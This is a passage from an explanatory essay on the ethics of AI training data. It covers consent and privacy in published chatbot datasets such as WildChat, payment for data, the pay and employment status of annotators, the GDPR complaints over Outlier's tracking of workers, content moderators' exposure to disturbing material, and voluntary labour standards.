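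Asking everyone mentioned in a chat for permission would be impossible in practice. Developers could instead remove names and quoted messages before training, or leave out chats that appear to contain them. This would lose some useful data and wouldn't catch everything, but it would at least put the burden on developers, who can do something about the problem.

### WildChat: free chatbot access for explicit consent

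*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can go wrong even when researchers ask openly for people's data. From April 2023 to May 2024, the researchers offered free access to two OpenAI models in return for permission to publish people's chats. They collected about a million conversations in 68 languages from roughly 205,000 IP addresses and released them for research.

Users had to agree twice before they could use the chatbot. The first screen explained what data the researchers would collect, how they might use it and that they might publish it. A second window asked specifically about publication. This was much clearer than a default setting deep in a menu. The reward was also substantial, because access to GPT-4 through ChatGPT cost $20 a month at the time.

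The other conditions are more doubtful. The agreement covered research, service improvement and product development, which excludes very few uses. About 30% of the internet addresses were in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT. Some of these people may have had no other way to use it, a possibility that *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) also raises. Users didn't need an account, which protected their identity but would have made it hard for them to prove which chats were theirs. Once other researchers had downloaded the data, the project could no longer recall every copy.

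Zhao and colleagues used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, and replaced each IP address with a code. They judged that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation to a person. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) examined 5,000 of the English conversations with a more powerful tool and still found personal details in over 70% of queries, including about half of the translation requests.

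That percentage overstates the danger, because the tool counted the names of organisations and of characters in stories. But the researchers found a real passport number, and private emails and messages that users had pasted in word for word. Almost 15% of queries touched on sensitive subjects, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that a search for names would miss. The researchers alerted WildChat's creators, who removed more information.

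The codes create another risk because the same IP address always gets the same code. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used the codes and users' locations to link conversations in a later version of WildChat that may have come from the same person. The study treats these links as uncertain because people can share or change IP addresses. Even so, linking a chat that mentions a small town to one that mentions a rare job may identify someone whom neither chat would identify alone.

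WildChat's users knowingly agreed to publication, and the data has helped researchers learn how people use chatbots. But the people whose emails they pasted in had not agreed, and better wording on the users' consent screen would not have obtained those people's consent.

### Does payment corrupt consent?

Some ethicists worry that money makes people ignore risks they would otherwise take seriously. The concern comes from medical research, where an "undue inducement" is an offer so attractive that it distorts someone's judgement. It seems stronger for data than for many jobs, because people are paid now, while any harm is uncertain and may come years later. Payment also has the most influence on people who need the money. If $50 a month persuades mainly poor people to share their phone records, they will end up with less privacy than richer people.

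Evidence from medicine is fairly reassuring. Halpern and colleagues (2021) offered patients different amounts, up to $500, to join two real clinical trials. In one trial, the highest payment more than doubled the share who agreed. The researchers found no sign that money made people less sensitive to risk or that it mainly influenced the poor. But those patients could ask staff about the risks, and an ethics committee had reviewed the trials, protections that a person installing an app doesn't have.

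The reply is that companies already take most of this data without paying for it. A user whose data is used for training by default faces the same privacy risk as one who gets paid, and she may not know she had a choice. An offer of money draws her attention to the exchange and gives her a reason to read the terms. Banning payment while allowing unpaid training by default would protect nobody's privacy and would leave poorer users without the money.

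This reply is convincing when refusing leaves a person no worse off than before the offer. It fails when the company makes the service worse or more expensive for people who refuse and calls the difference a reward. It also doesn't cover the friend, colleague or sister whose words the user sells, and the pizza experiment suggests that even a trivial payment can make people less careful with other people's data. The case for paying is therefore strongest for data that is mostly about the seller, such as her own ratings or code, and weakest for recordings and messages.

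A developer could also reduce the harm of a hasty decision by waiting, say, 30 days before training on chats it has paid for. A user who changed her mind in that time could delete her chats before they were used. Letting her keep the money would cost the developer little and would make withdrawing as easy as agreeing.

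## What are the people who do this work owed?

Privacy law is the main protection for people who share their chats. Those who rate answers for a living also need employment law, but most of it covers only employees, and data vendors usually hire them as independent contractors.

An American employee is owed the minimum wage, overtime and, in most cases, pay for compulsory training. Her employer also pays half of her Social Security and Medicare taxes. A contractor is owed what her contract promises, and she pays both halves of those taxes herself. US federal law also counts an employee's waiting time as work if she is "engaged to wait", but not if she is "waiting to be engaged" and free to do other things. An annotator who has to watch a screen to catch tasks seems closer to being "engaged to wait", but the rule doesn't cover her if she is a contractor.

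Employee status does less to protect Americans from losing their jobs, because most US employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. In much of Europe, employees can challenge an unfair dismissal, but a platform may be able to end a contractor's work by closing her account.

Under California's ABC test, a worker is an employee, even if her agreement calls her a contractor, unless the company proves that she is free from its control, that her work is outside its usual business and that she has an independent trade of the same kind. The second condition looks hard for a data vendor to meet, because annotation is its usual business. The law exempts some licensed professions, so the answer may differ for doctors and lawyers.

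Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2020 that a man who photographed shop displays for a crowdwork platform was an employee. He could refuse any job, but he had done 2,978 in 11 months. The platform let people take several jobs at once only after they had completed enough earlier ones, and the court thought this pushed him to keep accepting work.

Outlier, Scale AI's platform, also seems to push people to keep working. Thomas Le Bonniec studied it for two years for DiPLab, a research group on platform labour. Workers told him about bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. If each task took five minutes, 200 would take nearly 17 hours. Such a bonus weakens the claim that the company lets workers choose their own hours, though it doesn't prove that they are employees.

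### Lawsuits in the United States

Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in California in December 2024, alleging that it had misclassified annotators as contractors and underpaid them. Amber Rogowicz made similar allegations a month later and said she had earned less than the minimum wage. In May 2025, a worker on DataAnnotation filed a proposed class action against its owner, Surge AI. Workers have also made misclassification claims against Mercor.

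These complaints are allegations. The US Department of Labor investigated Scale's compliance with federal wage law and dropped the investigation in May 2025. Dropping it wasn't a ruling in the company's favour, and workers could still pursue their own claims.

Workers also accuse Scale of "bait-and-switch" recruitment, advertising high pay and then offering less, according to The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*. Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reports that the company disputes this.

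In an older case, from 2012, workers sued CrowdFlower, a company that distributed small online tasks, alleging that they had earned less than the minimum wage. The company eventually agreed to settle for more than $500,000, but a settlement sets no precedent for other annotators.

Contracts can also make it harder to sue. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, reports that a crowdwork platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action. A worker owed $200 could easily spend more than that suing alone, but thousands of workers with the same complaint can share the cost of a lawyer.

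### New rules for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive makes it easier for people to prove that they are employees. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, as long as the work is done in the EU, even if the platform is based elsewhere. An annotator in Milan who works for a company in San Francisco could therefore benefit from it.

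Some of its rules protect genuine contractors too. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. If a platform withholds pay, it must explain why in writing. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Platforms can't use data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about workers when those workers aren't working or offering to work.

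Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company by itself, so an annotator in a country that missed the deadline has to rely on existing national law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can. Spain introduced a presumption of employment in 2021, but only for delivery riders.

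The directive doesn't help an annotator in Nairobi, even if her work ends up in a product that Europeans use. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, says the millions of people who do such work are concentrated in poorer countries, where high youth unemployment and weak regulation make outsourcing easy. A global treaty could cover them. In June 2025, delegates to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, chose to draft a binding convention on platform work and a non-binding recommendation. They scheduled the second round of negotiations for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and the United States has ratified very few ILO conventions.

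### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI over its AI training platform, Outlier. Two were filed in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. They allege that Outlier tracks its workers unlawfully, subjects them to invasive identity checks and ignores their requests for their own data. noyb says in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) that Outlier has more than 900,000 freelance workers. Each complaint concerns one worker, so the 900,000 figure doesn't show how many people the alleged practices affected.

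Scale has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*. That slows coordination, and regulators in different countries could reach different conclusions.

According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the Dutch complaint describes a record of one worker's internet traffic on 22 May 2026 that showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and several other companies. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory, which records how people use websites, logged cursor movements and keyboard input and sent data every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session.

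The filings mention up to 19 trackers. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, an Italian investigation (Carrer, 2026), cites a DiPLab report published earlier in October that counted 16 tracking tools. The report says some of the data also went to AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

noyb's lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser asks why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks someone is working on. The question is especially awkward for Facebook, because its owner, Meta, holds 49% of Scale and is also a customer. A more ordinary explanation is advertising. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025) says the company shares personal information with social media and advertising networks to market its services. That would explain trackers on a recruitment page better than trackers on a page where people are already working.

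Workers have to send identity documents and a video of their face to Persona, a verification company. According to the complaints, Outlier repeats these checks without explaining why. Scale's policy allows checks at sign-up and "at regular intervals thereafter", and lets the company keep the results, including face measurements, for up to two years after the person last uses the service.

Scale has a good reason to check who is working. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European annotators' accounts. Someone could pass a single check at sign-up and sell the account the next day, which is a reason to repeat the check.

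The legal basis is more doubtful. Scale's policy cites a legitimate interest in preventing fraud, but the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone, so Scale would also need explicit consent or another exception. The Platform Work Directive wouldn't rule out the checks themselves. It lets a platform check that a face matches the account holder's, but bans searching a database to identify someone by their face.

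Between December 2025 and May 2026, four workers asked to see what data Outlier held about them, and noyb says none got an answer. Companies normally have a month to reply, or up to three for complicated requests. They can refuse an excessive request, but only in exceptional cases, according to a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice reported in the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*. These requests could help workers get paid, since activity records may show how long a worker waited or why the company rejected their work.

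Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" on 28 October. It said it tells contributors about its practices, requires their consent, and uses the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential information and pay people accurately. It also said it doesn't sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models. noyb has asked the regulators to investigate and consider fines, but none has ruled on the complaints.

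### Is agreement free when work depends on it?

On some projects, a separate Scale tool takes screenshots of workers' screens about once a minute and sometimes records video. Workers turn it on themselves, but *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Scale's notice for the tool gives legitimate interests as the legal basis under the GDPR and says the company doesn't rely on consent.

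A worker can refuse the monitoring tool and still work on other projects, but she can't start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it. How free she is to refuse depends on how much other work is available. If she could work 20 hours a week with monitored projects but only five without them, at the same hourly rate, refusing would cost her three-quarters of her income.

European regulators' doubts about employees' consent apply here too. A contractor may be in a weaker position than an employee, because a platform can stop offering her tasks without dismissing her. A company can avoid the problem of consent by relying on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis, but it then has to justify the monitoring.

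A vendor that pays by the hour needs some way to check the hours, but the screen tool is intrusive. It takes one picture a minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day, and these can include private messages or other tabs. Scale deletes most of them after seven days, and the tool doesn't record the webcam, the microphone or keystrokes that aren't visible on screen. However, an automated detection can lead Scale to suspend an account or withhold pay, in severe cases because of a single picture, so workers need a way to explain the picture to a human.

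Advertising trackers are much harder to defend, because a company can pay someone accurately without telling TikTok which page she is on. The company also could not easily argue that its contract with her requires them. Under another ruling that the Law Society of Ireland describes, a company can rely on a contract to justify using data only if the use is objectively indispensable and no less intrusive alternative exists. Scale could switch off advertising trackers for everyone who is logged in to work, so that nobody has to accept them to get paid.

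### Harm from disturbing material

In late 2021 OpenAI hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to label toxic text in Kenya. Some of the text described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in detail. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter to help keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. TIME reported in January 2023 that the workers took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI's contracts with Sama set a rate of $12.50 an hour, which also had to cover Sama's other costs.

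Workers told TIME they were expected to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. All four who spoke to the magazine said the work had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions. They had a right to see counsellors, but found the sessions unhelpful and hard to fit around their targets. Sama said one-to-one sessions were available at any time. The company ended the work in February 2022, eight months earlier than planned.

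Four interviews can't establish how common such harm was. Most later evidence comes from social media moderators, who handle similar material but often see images and video as well. In 2023, more than 180 former Facebook moderators in Kenya sued Meta and its contractors over their treatment. An appeal court ruled in 2024 that Meta could face the case in Kenya, but it didn't decide whether the company was liable. In medical reports for the case, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all 144 moderators he assessed. They had all joined the lawsuit, so the rate among all moderators is probably lower, but 144 is still a large number of seriously ill people.

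In 2020, Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who alleged that their work had caused them psychological harm. In January 2025, annotators sued Scale AI with similar allegations about tasks involving subjects such as suicide and child abuse. Scale said it warned people about sensitive content, let them opt out at any time and offered wellbeing support. Another vendor, Appen, says it offers counselling, according to Tech Policy Press.

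Counselling treats harm after it has begun, so limiting how much disturbing material each person sees matters more. A developer can use existing models to sort the obvious cases and ask people only about the difficult ones. The form of payment matters too, because an annotator on a piece rate loses money whenever she takes a break or skips an upsetting passage. A right to opt out is therefore worth much more if she gets other work at the same pay.

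### Can a deal benefit both sides and still be unfair?

Suppose an annotator's best alternative pays $2 an hour, and her work is worth $12 an hour to a developer. Any wage between those amounts leaves both better off. At $3 she gets $1 of the $10 gain, and at $7 she gets half. Someone who calls the $3 wage exploitative can accept that she is better off with the job and still object that the developer uses her lack of better alternatives to keep nearly all of the gain.

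Philosophers disagree about what a fair wage is. Alan Wertheimer judged the price in a deal against the price in a competitive market, where neither side can take special advantage of the other. By that standard, pay is probably too low if half a dozen large buyers hold it down. But if thousands of qualified people compete for each job, $3 might be the competitive wage. Jeremy Snyder argues that an employer who depends on someone's labour owes her enough to live on, even if others would do the job for less.

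A company can take on duties to people by choosing to hire them, even if they would be worse off without the job. Similarly, nobody has to rent out a spare room, but anyone who does has to make it safe, even if the tenant would otherwise sleep outside. This is a reply to people who defend low pay by pointing out that a company that hires nobody in Nairobi seems to do nothing wrong, yet helps people there less than a company that pays $3. They commonly argue that it would be odd to condemn only the company that pays $3.

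A more practical objection is that higher pay could mean fewer jobs. This is a serious risk for simple ratings, because AI feedback is already a much cheaper substitute. The objection is weaker where the developer needs a person. OpenAI, for example, could have paid the Kenyan workers several times as much without noticeably affecting its budget, because its contracts with Sama were worth only about $200,000 in total.

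### Equal pay across countries

The main argument for paying everyone on a project the same rate is that a preference label from Kenya can be as useful to a developer as one from California, and the developer charges the same for the finished model wherever the labels came from. In practice, vendors pay much more in America and Europe, AFP reports. Data labellers generally earn little for their level of education.

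The argument for local rates is that money buys different amounts in different places. If living costs in one country are 40% of those in the United States, $15 an hour buys as much there as $37.50 does in the United States, and a worker there would need only $6 an hour to have the same standard of living as an American paid $15. Very high rates could also draw teachers and nurses away from work their neighbours need. And if vendors had to pay the same everywhere, many would probably hire mainly in rich countries, where recruiting and managing people is easier for them.

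Local rates are easier to defend as a way to give people similar living standards than as a way to pay each person as little as she will accept. A vendor that defends them on the basis of living standards should be willing to guarantee a local living wage. It should also tell annotators how it sets rates, because living costs can't explain an otherwise unexplained difference in pay between two people with the same qualifications in the same city.

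### Training a replacement

Most of the Outlier workers who spoke to The Guardian believed they were training their own replacements. One artist described "internalised shame and guilt" about it. They may be wrong about how soon AI will be able to do their jobs, but what data buyers ask for makes the worry reasonable. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from their past and current jobs. This can get the contractors into trouble, because the files may belong to an employer.

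Better pay for annotators only partly answers this complaint. Suppose AI would cost each of 1,000 translators $10,000 in lost income, and a vendor needs only 50 of them to train it. The vendor offers $5,000 each. It easily finds 50, because a translator who refuses will be replaced by someone who accepts and will lose the income anyway. Translators as a group receive $250,000 and lose $10 million. Even if the vendor doubled the fee, the other 950 would get nothing.

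Customers would gain from cheaper translation, possibly by more than the translators lose, so it doesn't follow that the vendor should stop. But the losses fall on an entire occupation, and compensation has to come from collective bargaining or public policy. A vendor owes the individual annotator an honest account of what the work is for, so that she can decide whether to take part. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* says workers often don't know who they are labelling for or why. Some secrecy protects clients' plans, but a vendor could say "this trains a translation system" without naming the client.

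### The case that workers choose this

Scale says in a statement quoted by Tech Policy Press that platforms like its own offer "flexible, on-demand earning opportunities" and let people decide their own hours. This is true for many people. A doctor or a student can earn extra money from home without working a fixed shift or committing to a career. Many of the workers in Eastern Eye's report used the work to supplement another income. If they keep coming back, they presumably prefer it to their alternatives.

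Research on other jobs suggests flexibility can be worth a lot, but only if the worker controls it. A 2019 study of Uber drivers estimated they gained more than twice as much from driving as they would have under less flexible arrangements. Mas and Pallais (2017) asked applicants for call-centre jobs to choose between combinations of pay and hours. Most would give up little or no pay to set their own schedule, but the average applicant would give up 20% of their pay to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice.

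Outlier's workers describe work that comes at short notice. Le Bonniec told Reuters that "you work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available". According to Carrer, the platform releases tasks in batches, and the first people to click get them. Workers typically had about 20 minutes for a task and got half pay if they ran over. A worker named Clara said she rushed from one task to the next because other workers would otherwise take them. Although she could stop at any time, she could earn only when tasks were available.

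Pay also varies relative to local alternatives. Even micro1's lowest advertised rate is far above what Shoba Kirubakaran earns packing aprons in an Indian factory, so it could greatly improve her life if she qualified and got enough hours. But the lowest-paid Kenyan workers earned less than the $1.52 an hour that TIME gave as the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist. SOMO cites reports that workers in the Philippines labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI for less than the legal minimum.

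In Europe, DiPLab interviewed 35 Outlier workers, most of them graduates living in expensive countries. They made about €1,200 a month on average, 30% less than the cost of living. The sample is small, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Still, recruitment adverts had promised some of them $30 to $40 an hour. A worker's decision to take a job is good evidence that it beats the alternatives only if the advert described the job accurately.

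### Terms that a worker or buyer can check

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford and the WZB research centre in Berlin, scores platforms out of ten for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. In 2023 it gave Remotasks, another Scale AI platform, one point. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, published guidelines in 2022 for developers that buy annotation. Both sets of standards are voluntary, so they work best when a developer writes them into its contract with the vendor and asks for records that show compliance.

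The table restates the standards' main principles as tests that a buyer or an annotator could apply. The tests for disclosure and tracking go further than the standards do, to address the disputes over Outlier.

| Good term | How to check it | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| A living wage | Divide total pay by all hours, including training and waiting, and compare the result with the local living wage | Partnership on AI; Fairwork requires at least the local minimum wage |
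| Payment for completed work | Count late payments and rejected tasks, and see whether each rejection came with a reason | Fairwork |
| Realistic time limits | Run a pilot with ordinary annotators and set the limit from their times | Partnership on AI |
| Clear instructions | Have people outside the project try them before the work starts | Partnership on AI |
| A stable contract | Look for notice periods before changes to pay or terms | Fairwork |
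| A real appeal | Ask how many suspended workers reached a human, how long it took and how many got their accounts back | Fairwork |
| Protection from disturbing material | Check for warnings, limits on exposure and other work at the same pay for people who opt out | Fairwork |
| Freedom to organise | Read the contract for bans on discussing pay or waivers of collective legal action | Fairwork |
| Honest disclosure | Ask an annotator what the work will train | The disputes described above |
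| Limited tracking | List every company that receives data during a work session and the reason it needs it | The disputes described above |
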